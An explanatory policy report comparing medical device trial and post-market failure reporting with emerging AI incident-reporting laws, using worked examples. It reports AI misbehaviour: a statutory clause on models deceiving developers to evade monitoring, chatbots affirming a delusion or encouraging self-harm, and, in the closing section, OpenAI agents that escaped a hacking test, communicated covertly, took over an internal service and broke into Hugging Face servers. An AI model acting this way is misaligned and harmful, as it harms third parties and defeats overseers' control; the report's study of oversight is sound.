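# Failure reporting in medical device trials as a model for AI safety research

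## How device failures are reported, and the argument for copying it

Medical devices range from tongue depressors to pacemakers to software that reads scans. In the United States, the companies that test and sell them must report serious failures to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the government agency that decides which devices may go on sale and can act against them afterwards. Separately, scientific journals and research methodologists expect doctors who publish the results of a device trial to report the device's harms as fully as its benefits. Since about 2023, some researchers and policy advisers have proposed similar rules for companies that develop AI.

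To illustrate the medical rules, suppose a company has built an AI tool that flags strokes on brain scans in emergency departments. When the tool finds signs of a stroke, it alerts the stroke team, which starts treatment based on the alert alone. A scan that the tool passes as clear joins the ordinary queue, where a radiologist may not read it for hours. The federal rules for device trials, *Investigational Device Exemptions* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), exempt noninvasive diagnostic tools if doctors confirm each diagnosis by an established method. Here the team doesn't wait for confirmation, so the rules apply.

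### During the trial

The company is the trial's sponsor, meaning it is responsible for the trial. The doctors who run the trial at each hospital are the investigators. To protect the people in the study, an ethics board (called an institutional review board in US law) must approve the plan before any patient takes part.

The trial randomly assigns patients either to have their scans go through the tool or to join a control group, whose scans get the usual reading from a radiologist. Stroke patients often die or end up disabled whatever anyone does, and the control group shows how often that happens without the tool.

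Suppose the trial plan warns that the tool will miss some small strokes. In the fourth month, the software attaches one patient's result to another patient's scan, and a woman with a large clot is reported as clear, waits three hours and loses her speech. Any unwanted medical occurrence in a participant is an adverse event, whether or not the device caused it, so a stroke trial produces many of them. This one also falls into a narrower legal class, the unanticipated adverse device effect, which is a serious device-related problem whose nature, severity or frequency the trial plan did not identify. It qualifies because the plan mentioned missed strokes but not swapped results.

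The eCFR's *§ 812.150 Reports* requires two reports. The investigator must report to the sponsor and the ethics board within 10 working days of learning of the effect. The sponsor must evaluate the problem and send its findings to the FDA, every ethics board reviewing the trial and every participating investigator within 10 working days of first being notified. If both take the full time allowed, the news reaches the FDA after about four weeks. The reports are meant to protect patients still in the trial. Investigators at other hospitals can start checking for swapped results, and a board can withdraw its approval.

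### In the published paper

When the trial ends, the investigators write it up for a medical journal, often with the sponsor's staff. Their readers are doctors deciding whether to use the tool, patients, and researchers who pool the results of many trials. None of these readers saw the urgent reports. To weigh the tool's harms against its benefits, they need the harms section to include a denominator, the number of people, uses or hours from which the reported failures came, because four swapped results in 80 scans is a much higher failure rate than four in 1,000.

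Trial authors have a checklist for reporting harms, called CONSORT Harms. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues justify the checklist by pointing out that published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides. They also concede that even candidly reported trials are poor at detecting some harms, because trials are short, often exclude patients with other illnesses, and are too small to catch rare events. If the stroke tool swaps results once in 20,000 scans, the fault has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000 scans.

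### After sale

Suppose the company fixes the cause it found, the FDA lets the tool on to the market, and several hundred hospitals buy it. Collecting safety information from this point on is called post-market surveillance. At one hospital, which uses different software to store scans, results get swapped again. A radiologist notices in time and nobody is harmed.

A swapped stroke result is a malfunction, a failure to perform as intended, and the manufacturer may have to report it even though no one was hurt. The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a report if the malfunction would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again, as this one plainly would. The manufacturer must report within 30 calendar days of learning about the malfunction from any source, and must also investigate the event and evaluate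 its cause. The limit drops to 5 working days when someone must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

Hospitals have lighter duties. They must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days, but they normally need to report a serious injury only to the manufacturer. Reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is optional. The FDA would therefore hear of the swapped result only if the radiologist's hospital chose to report it or the manufacturer found out and filed a report. Many of these reports end up in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of suspected device problems. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History* says that the purpose of reporting is to detect and correct problems in good time, and that the agency, despite its legal powers,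 relies on the goodwill of the firms and hospitals involved.

### Where the rules came from

Congress gave the FDA its modern powers over devices in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Concern about injuries from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, had spurred interest in a law (Tarver, 2026, *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*). The act created the legal route for trying unapproved devices on patients and the requirement to report adverse events after sale, according to the FDA's *A History of Medical Device Regulation & Oversight in the United States*. Manufacturers have had to file reports since December 1984, and a 1990 act extended the requirement to hospitals. The core of the present system is a regulation of 11 December 1995, the FDA's *Medical Device User Facility and Manufacturer Reporting, Certification and Registration* (1995), which took effect the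 following July. The rules for papers developed separately. CONSORT, a minimum list of what a report of a randomised trial should contain, first appeared in 1996 (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*). Its 2001 version had only one item on harms. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* attributes the separate CONSORT Harms checklist of 2004 to accumulating evidence that trial authors reported harms badly.

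### The argument for AI

AI developers already publish some of this material in their own formats. They usually release a major model with a system card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card mostly covers what testers found before release. If something goes wrong later, a developer may explain what happened in an incident post on its website. The developer largely decides whether to write a post and what to include. However, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes new laws in the European Union, California and New York that require the most serious incidents to be reported to the authorities.

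Several groups have looked to other industries for more regular ways to report failures. The National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, recommended adverse event reporting for AI in 2023. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws lessons from reporting systems in other sectors. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub modeled partly on the FDA's system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine safety-critical industries, from nuclear power to pesticides.

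The version closest to government came from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice in September 2024, the month of the veto of SB 1047, a state bill on AI safety. They start from the observation that even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every serious bad outcome, so somebody has to collect what happens after release. They expect four benefits:

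- Regulators would learn of harms that nobody had thought to list.
- Companies would fix faults before those faults became expensive.
- Government and industry would have the same information and could act on it together.
- The cost would stay low, because a company does paperwork only when something has gone wrong.

They acknowledge several obstacles. Someone has to define a reportable event, and an agency needs staff to read and investigate the reports. Mandatory incident reporting to the US cybersecurity agency is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed that. People also under-report even when the law requires them to report, as with reactions to vaccines. They recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, requiring developers to report while inviting users to do so, and passing the reports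 to agencies that already have authority in the relevant field. They also suggest that developers who test enough before release and publish a summary of the results could be exempt from some mandatory reporting.

The fullest academic statement is by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. It is not an independent second opinion, since three of its four authors also worked on the California report. Put together from these sources, the argument for copying the medical rules has four premises:

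1. The developer holds most of the evidence that its system has failed, and has reasons not to share it.
2. The medical rules bring out failures that would otherwise stay hidden.
3. Those rules do not depend on features that AI lacks, such as a fixed product, a list of expected failures, countable use and enrolled participants.
4. Reports lead to corrections.

If all four hold, AI developers and safety researchers should report failures in much the way that device makers and trial authors do.

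AI developers can hold evidence of risk that outsiders cannot see. Gailmard and colleagues give the example of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who warned publicly in 2023 that AI could raise the risk of biological attack. The warning was based on internal studies with outside specialists, and the company had not made the evidence public. Outsiders who want to know how AI fails in use have to rely largely on the press. Public incident databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, whereas developers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. Bommasani and colleagues report that on a 2024 index of openness, AI developers scored an average of 15% for disclosing the effects of their models in use, their lowest score in any area. Developers stay silent for ordinary commercial reasons, such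 as protecting trade secrets, and Wei and Heim add that the prospect of a fine can deter people from reporting to a regulator.

The premise is limited to "most" of the evidence because some harms never show up in a company's logs, which is part of the case for letting users report too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

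Advocates cite the FDA's record as evidence that medical rules can expose failures. Gailmard and colleagues begin their history with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug that killed more than 100 people in the 1930s after its maker sold it without safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it required drug companies to report adverse reactions. Gailmard and colleagues credit the FDA's reporting systems since then with a significant part in identifying unsafe products and prompting recalls. The wording of the device rules also helps, because a manufacturer must report when information reasonably suggests that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and so cannot wait for proof. Outside medicine, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting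 systems.

The premise about missing features needs the most explanation. The stroke tool in its trial is one product with one job. The trial's plan lists what might go wrong, its sponsor can count the scans, and every patient is on a register. A general-purpose chatbot has none of this. Its developer changes it while people are using it, and its users, who were never enrolled in anything, use it in ways nobody planned for. Counting failures is also difficult. Sidhu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the same failure in many separate deployments is one incident or many.

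Advocates have an answer to the point about lists. Gailmard and colleagues argue that the FDA's systems let it watch for risks without specifying them in advance. Bommasani and colleagues want AI events defined by the damage done, for example to life, property or finances, so that regulators need not foresee the cause. The natural model for the other three features is the reporting required after a device goes on sale. A manufacturer's duty to report covers patients who never joined a trial, and a single event triggers it, with no denominator needed. The duty also extends to malfunctions that would be dangerous in "a similar device" from the same manufacturer, so it can deal to some extent with a product that keeps changing.

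Gailmard and colleagues cite evidence from automated driving and cybersecurity that reports lead to corrections. Developers of automated driving systems had to send US regulators crash data within a day, which allowed quick identification of software faults and timely recall notices. In a pilot scheme that began in 2022, the US cybersecurity agency warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, which led to the repair of more than 3 million weaknesses. Gailmard and colleagues see two ways that reports could lead to corrections in AI. Developers could learn from one another's failures and change their own systems before they failed in the same way. Regulators could also use their existing powers. The FDA, the Federal Trade Commission and the road safety agency can act against unsafe or deceptive products, including ones that contain AI, once they know which products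 have problems.

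## Which events count as reportable failures

The second time the stroke tool swapped results, a radiologist caught the mistake and the patient was not harmed, but the manufacturer would still have to report it. In most places, a developer whose chatbot failed in a comparable way would not have to report the failure. Much of the difference comes from how medical device rules and AI rules define a reportable event.

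### The vocabulary of device failures

Most of the terms come from three texts. ISO 14155 is the international standard for running device trials. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers devices both in trials and on sale. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 803 sets the reporting duties that begin once a device is on sale, and section 803.3 defines the terms.

An adverse event happens to a person, as when a trial participant slips on the hospital stairs. In ISO 14155, a device deficiency is an inadequacy in the product's identity, quality, reliability, safety or performance, or in its instructions. Either can occur without the other. If the stroke tool swaps the results of two patients who are both free of stroke, there is a deficiency but no adverse event.

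A malfunction is one kind of deficiency. The performance that section 803.3 expects of a device includes every claim on its label, so the yardstick is what the manufacturer promised. (People who publish trials of AI tools use a related term, performance error, which comes from a checklist called CONSORT-AI.)

A use error is something the user does, or fails to do, that produces a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. ISO 14155 classes use errors, such as a nurse uploading the wrong patient's scan, as device deficiencies. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists user error among the factors that can make an event reportable in the US. The EU's definition of an incident after sale is narrower. It includes "use-error due to ergonomic features", which covers a nurse who confuses two nearly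 identical buttons but probably not one who never opened the manual.

US rules define a serious injury as one that threatens life, permanently impairs the body, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent impairment. The woman who lost her speech had a serious injury if the loss was permanent. The EU's equivalent, a serious deterioration in health, can also be temporary.

### The recurrence test

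Section 803.3 of the US rules does not define "near miss", but the rules do cover some near misses. A malfunction that hurt nobody is reportable if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The second swapped result was reportable under this test.

Manufacturers can't exclude a fault from reporting because it is rare, since the test requires them to assume it will recur. A manufacturer that expects one swapped result in ten years still has to consider what that result would do to a stroke patient. Manufacturers also can't exclude a fault because someone happened to catch it in time.

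Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in the FDA's public database on devices with AI functions. Of these, 857 (91%) recorded a malfunction rather than an injury or a death, compared with 77% for other devices. A rule that covered only injuries and deaths would have brought in 86 reports at most. Many of the 857 malfunction reports were of little value, however. In one, for example, the user of a blood glucose monitor had put in an expired cartridge.

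European device law also covers near misses, but in different words. After sale, an incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. In a trial, a deficiency is reportable if it could have led to a serious adverse event had circumstances been less fortunate. The EU trial test is based on the harm the original event could have caused, while the US test is based on the harm that could result if it happened again, but the two would usually give the same result.

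Both leave the manufacturer to decide what "likely" or "might" means for its own product. The answer is obvious for a swapped stroke result, but much less so for software whose mistakes are frequent, small and mostly harmless.

### Definitions for AI

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers (the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name) to report serious incidents. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

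- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition uses the word "leads", so, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, it covers only harm that has occurred and excludes near misses. EU legislators had put "might have led" into device law seven years earlier but left it out of this definition.

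The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunction". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes that a system malfunctions when any function fails to perform as intended, or when performance falls below what the provider stated in its technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. This threshold for malfunction is low and closely resembles the US definition for devices. The threshold for harm is much higher. The Commission's list of serious harms to health, adapted from guidance on the device regulation, includes hospital admission, temporary impairment of a body function, and a psychological disease severe enough to interfere with daily life.

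The draft defines causes fairly broadly. An incident counts if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This includes harm that comes through a person's decision, as when a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The draft is stricter about how the system was used, excluding harm from wrong and unexpected use unless the provider could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. Because people use chatbots in so many ways, whether a chatbot incident counts would often depend on what the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

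Providers of AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, have a much narrower reporting duty under the AI Act. Under Article 73(10), set out in the European Commission's *Article 73*, they report only breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries remain reportable under the device regulation. If the stroke tool were on sale in Europe and a swapped result left a patient disabled, the manufacturer would report to the device authority and would not have to report under the AI Act as well. If the tool missed strokes far more often in one ethnic group, the manufacturer might have to report under the AI Act, though the Commission's draft would limit that duty to large-scale interference with rights.

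California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train), has a different kind of definition. A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
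- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its own developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The statute defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause covers an event that has hurt nobody, and it excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it. If a thief copied the complete weights of a frontier model, the theft would not be reportable under these definitions until somebody was dead or injured.

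The deception clause works quite differently from the recurrence test, although it is sometimes described as California's version of near-miss reporting. The clause covers one dangerous behaviour that its drafters had in mind, while the recurrence test applies to any malfunction, including those no drafter imagined. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) adopts California's definition, so it has the same strengths and gaps. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

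Two further definitions impose no legal duty but have influenced the ones that do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Its four categories of harm are close to the AI Act's, but its definition is broader because it includes "use". If a fraudster clones a voice with software that works as intended, the OECD's definition covers the resulting harm, while it is doubtful whether anything has malfunctioned under the AI Act. The OECD calls an event that could have led to harm but didn't an AI hazard.

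The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn largely from news stories, has the loosest definition. It accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, and nobody has to prove that the system caused it. Such a loose definition is workable because an entry doesn't oblige any company to do anything.

Such differences have already mattered. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treated the event as one OpenAI had no duty to report, while *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argued that it was reportable under the EU Act.

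The table sets the definitions side by side. The device rows cover products on sale.

| Rule or definition | Trigger | Do near misses count? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | Yes | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | FDA |
| EU device rules | An incident that led, might have led or might lead to death, serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat | Yes | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a public health threat | National device authority |
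| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 73) | An incident or malfunction that leads to one of four harms | No | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | A serious incident, as above | No | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
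| California SB 53 | One of four listed events | Only deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| OECD | Development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm | No, they are "hazards" | None | None |
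| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm with AI implicated | Yes | None | The database, which takes submissions from anyone |

The EU carried over the 15-, 10- and 2-day reporting deadlines from its medical device regulation to the AI Act, but not the requirement to report near misses.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the EU's AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to move its dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites delays in technical standards for high-risk systems and in the national authorities that would oversee those systems as reasons for the amendments, which took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

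According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The legislators did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* still gives its starting date as 2 August 2026.

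The duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems began sixteen months before the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. On the most natural reading, no provider has to report under Article 73 yet, and many won't have to afterwards either. The Act will generally cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly from then on, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in early 2027 and doesn't change significantly could remain outside the reporting rules indefinitely.

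A separate duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable or widespread enough to do harm on a large scale. The chapter containing this duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The duty's wording, reproduced in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents but sets no fixed number of days. The Commission's draft guidance does not cover this duty, so its helpful detail on causes and psychological harm does not formally apply to chatbots built on such models.

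California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's will follow in 2027. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. They also criticize the EU's definition for leaving out many harms that people would ordinarily call serious. So the AI-specific reporting duties in force in December 2026 apply to a small number of companies that make the largest models. A hospital supplier, a bank or a school software firm has no reporting duty unless an older law covers its product.

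### A monitor that fails to send an alert

Three cases show how much the wording of a reporting rule affects which events count as reportable. The first is a real case from Babic and colleagues, who describe two reports about software that lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rhythms and alarms remotely. Both times, the software failed to send emergency alerts to the people who should have received them, and neither patient was seriously harmed.

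This is a very clear case of a reportable malfunction under the US rules. The product exists to send alerts, it didn't send them, and a patient whose heart stops during the next failure could die. The case would also be reportable under EU device law, which covers incidents that "might lead" to a death. The AI Incident Database could accept it as a near harm, and the OECD would classify it as a hazard. It would not be a serious incident under the AI Act, because none of the harms the Act lists has occurred, and Article 73(10) would in any case leave it to the device authority.

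A chatbot can fail in much the same way. Suppose a developer has built in a feature that shows a crisis line number to any user who mentions suicide, and an update switches it off for an afternoon. Engineers restore it, and as far as anyone knows nobody died. Under the recurrence test, the developer would have to report the failure because someone could well die if it happened again. None of the AI laws in the table would require a report. This is the easiest of the three cases for advocates of the medical model, because the failure is a single event with a clear date, the developer didn't deliver a function it had promised, and one change of wording would make the law cover it.

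### A tool that gives everyone an 80% chance

Suppose a diagnostic tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. Babic and colleagues use this example to argue that nobody can tell from one patient whether the tool has malfunctioned. Even if the tool's probabilities are perfectly accurate, one in five patients given an 80% chance will not have the disease.

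They then suppose that the tool is given 100 patients, 30 of whom have the disease, and gives all 100 an 80% chance of having it. The fault is now clear, because if that figure were right, about 80 of the patients would be ill. Chance would rarely move that number by more than about eight in either direction, so it can't explain a result of 30.

Suppose a diagnostic tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and only 30 are. No single case reveals the error. The 30 ill patients look like successes, and each of the 70 healthy ones is an ordinary one-in-five outcome that gives the doctor no reason to file a report. Even if doctors reported all 70, the regulator couldn't tell from the reports alone whether the tool was inaccurate, because an accurate tool that gave the same 80% to 350 patients would also produce about 70 false alarms. To tell the two tools apart, the regulator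 needs to know how many patients were given the 80% estimate and what happened to those no one reported.

This requires surprisingly little data. If the true risk were 80%, the odds against only three of the first ten patients having the disease would be more than a thousand to one. But the records need to be complete, with a score and an eventual diagnosis for every patient.

This failure fits the definition of a malfunction if the tool's label promises accurate probabilities, because the tool has then failed to perform as intended. A manufacturer that had compared scores with diagnoses might well have to report it, provided the error could lead to serious injury. But single-case reporting starts when somebody notices an event, and here there is no event to notice. EU device law partly addresses this by also requiring manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious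 incidents above the level they had foreseen. That requirement still depends on counting incidents, however, and it isn't clear that any of the 70 healthy patients would count as one.

General-purpose AI often fails in ways that individual users can't detect. Suppose a coding assistant leaves a security hole in 2% of the programs it writes, after an update that was meant to bring the figure down to 1%. No user could notice the difference, but the developer could find it by testing a large sample. If the reporting rule relied on user complaints, there could be plenty of reports of bad programs without anyone learning that the rate was twice what was intended.

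### A chatbot that agrees with a delusion

Suppose a man becomes convinced that his neighbours are poisoning his water. He tells a chatbot, which agrees with him and helps him gather evidence over several weeks. In the first version of this case, nothing else happens.

Whether the chatbot has malfunctioned depends on what it was supposed to do, which is hard to say. A medical device has a label stating its intended use, while a general-purpose chatbot has marketing and perhaps a published statement of how the developer wants it to behave. If that statement rules out encouraging delusions, the chatbot has failed by its developer's own standard. If there is no such statement, the developer could argue that the chatbot is meant to provide agreeable conversation. The device rules do not settle the matter. Mengesha and colleagues note that by May 2026 the FDA had approved no AI chatbot to diagnose,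 treat or cure a mental disorder, even though many people use general-purpose chatbots for their health.

Now suppose that the man stops drinking water and ends up in hospital. This meets the OECD's definition, because the use of an AI system has led to harm to a person's health. It also meets the AI Incident Database's definition once a newspaper reports the family's allegation. It doesn't meet California's, since the developer has not lost control of the model and one hospital admission is far from a catastrophe. Under the AI Act, the admission would probably count as serious harm, judging by the Commission's draft. The provider would then have to judge whether the man, who already believed in the poison, would have stopped drinking water without the chatbot's encouragement. Attributing harm is difficult enough with a glucose meter, and here the only evidence may be the man's own account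 and a log of his conversations.

The recurrence test made the silent monitor's failure reportable, but its result for the chatbot is less clear. If the chatbot agreed with one more deluded user, serious injury might not be likely. Suppose that one such conversation in 10,000 ends in a hospital admission. A single recurrence would then almost certainly not lead to an admission, but a million recurrences would lead to about 100. The test does not specify how many recurrences to consider. That hardly mattered for a device that treats one patient at a time, but it determines whether a failure is reportable for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

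Mengesha and colleagues avoid part of this problem in a related study of suicide and self-harm by counting conversations instead of injuries. They count any conversation in which a US user sought support and the AI encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, so no one has to prove that the chatbot caused a death. They found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. They estimate that those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of the behaviour.

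## Urgent reports while a trial or a test is running

When a device injures someone in a trial, other patients are usually still using the same device. The stroke tool was reading scans at every other hospital in the trial on the afternoon that the swapped result caused one woman to lose her speech. The United States and the European Union both set deadlines for reporting such injuries. AI developers face almost no such deadlines while they test a model, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented example of how a serious failure gets reported without them.

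### A serious injury in a device trial

Suppose the tool swapped the results on Monday 2 March 2026 and the hospital's investigator found out that day. The investigator has to decide whether the injury is reportable, which is hard because a stroke can destroy someone's speech regardless of what the software does. Under US law, in the eCFR's *Part 812—Investigational Device Exemptions*, the injury only has to be "caused by, or associated with" the device, so the investigator doesn't need proof that the software caused it.

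The investigator has ten working days, until 16 March, to tell the sponsor and the ethics board, but can act to protect the other patients before then. In an emergency, the investigator can depart from the trial plan, for instance by having a radiologist read every scan immediately, and report the departure within five working days.

The sponsor must evaluate the problem immediately. The sponsor's report consists of a standard FDA form and a cover letter analysing the event, according to *Amendments, Safety Reports & Annual Reports*, a guide for researchers at the University of California, San Francisco. If the investigator used all ten days, the sponsor's ten days end on 30 March.

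If the sponsor concludes that the fault puts patients at unreasonable risk, it must stop every trial, or part of a trial, that carries the risk. It must do so within five working days of reaching that conclusion, and no later than fifteen working days after first hearing of the injury, which here is 6 April. For a device as risky as this one, the sponsor needs approval from both the ethics board and the FDA to restart.

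A careful sponsor would stop within a day or two, but one that used all the time the rules allow could leave the tool running for five weeks after the woman was hurt.

The European rules require much faster reporting. Under Article 80 of the Medical Device Regulation, the sponsor must report "without delay" to every member state where the trial is running, a point the Norwegian Medical Products Agency stresses in *Safety reporting in clinical investigations*. The specific deadlines come from MDCG's *Safety reporting in clinical investigations of medical devices* (2020), guidance from a group with a representative from every EU country. The investigator has three calendar days to tell the sponsor. The sponsor then has two calendar days to report if the event points to an imminent risk of death or serious injury and other people need prompt protection, and seven calendar days otherwise. A fault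 that can swap any patient's result plausibly falls under the two-day deadline.

| Step | Latest date in the US | Latest date in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator learns of the injury | 2 March | 2 March |
| Investigator tells the sponsor | 16 March | 5 March |
| Sponsor tells the regulator | 30 March | 7 March |
| Sponsor stops the trial, if the risk is unreasonable | 6 April | Article 80 sets no date |

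Five days is too short to find the cause of a software fault, and the European rules let the sponsor send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. The sponsor and the investigator each rate the link between the device and the injury as "not related", "possible", "probable" or "causal", and the sponsor can skip the report only if both choose "not related". If they can't tell, they must choose "possible". Under the MDCG guidance, harm that depends on a diagnostic tool's false result can also count as caused by the device. This includes harm to a patient who missed an effective treatment because of the false result, as happened to the woman with the clot.

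The European duty is also wider. Suppose the tool misses a small stroke, as the trial plan warned it sometimes would, and the patient ends up disabled. A European sponsor has to report this within days. A US sponsor has to report it urgently only if such misses are worse or more frequent than the plan said. The European approach produces more reports, though MDCG allows regulators to agree a different timetable for trials in which the disease itself makes serious events common. The European form also includes the number of patients enrolled and devices used so far, so regulators can compare the number of events with the size of the trial.

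Under Article 80, as published by the consultancy Advisera, the countries involved coordinate their assessment of the reports and decide whether to change, suspend or end the trial. The public may hear nothing at this stage. In the US, the FDA won't confirm that a trial exists unless somebody has already made it public, although patients can get a copy of any report about a device used on them.

### Safety monitoring boards

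Urgent reports each cover a single event, so they can miss harms that are visible only in the totals. Suppose that after 500 patients, 30 of the 250 whose scans were processed by the tool have died, compared with 15 of the 250 in the control group. None of the 30 deaths would have surprised a doctor on its own. But if the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in only about one trial in fifty.

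The investigators normally can't see this gap, because they aren't shown the running totals, which could influence how they treat patients. Large trials therefore often have a safety monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians, independent of the sponsor, who periodically review the results for both groups. The board can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the sponsor decides. Boards usually want stronger evidence than a one-in-fifty gap before they recommend stopping, because each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm.

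US rules require a board of this kind only for emergency research on patients who can't give consent. In other trials, sponsors appoint one when they or the ethics board think the trial needs it.

### How the news of the Hugging Face break-in came out

The nearest counterpart in AI is a serious failure during a developer's own testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well some of its models could hack. Agents (copies of the models working on their own) got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

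- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents that were supposed to work separately could communicate. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
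- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in. It had also gone to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.
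- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19–20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI named itself in public.

The victim announced the break-in five days before the company responsible did. OpenAI doesn't seem to have been hiding anything between 13 and 19 July, because it didn't yet know. The more serious delay was inside the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some staff had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't know about it. They repaired the service and let the tests start again.

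The first public statement, by OpenAI (2026), gave preliminary findings but didn't mention the signs from May and June. Executives at other AI companies asked for more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. In the report, which came 36 days after the first statement, OpenAI described the missed signs and conceded that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted two other disclosures in the report, that agents had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems and that training may have rewarded the kind of behaviour that led to the break-in.

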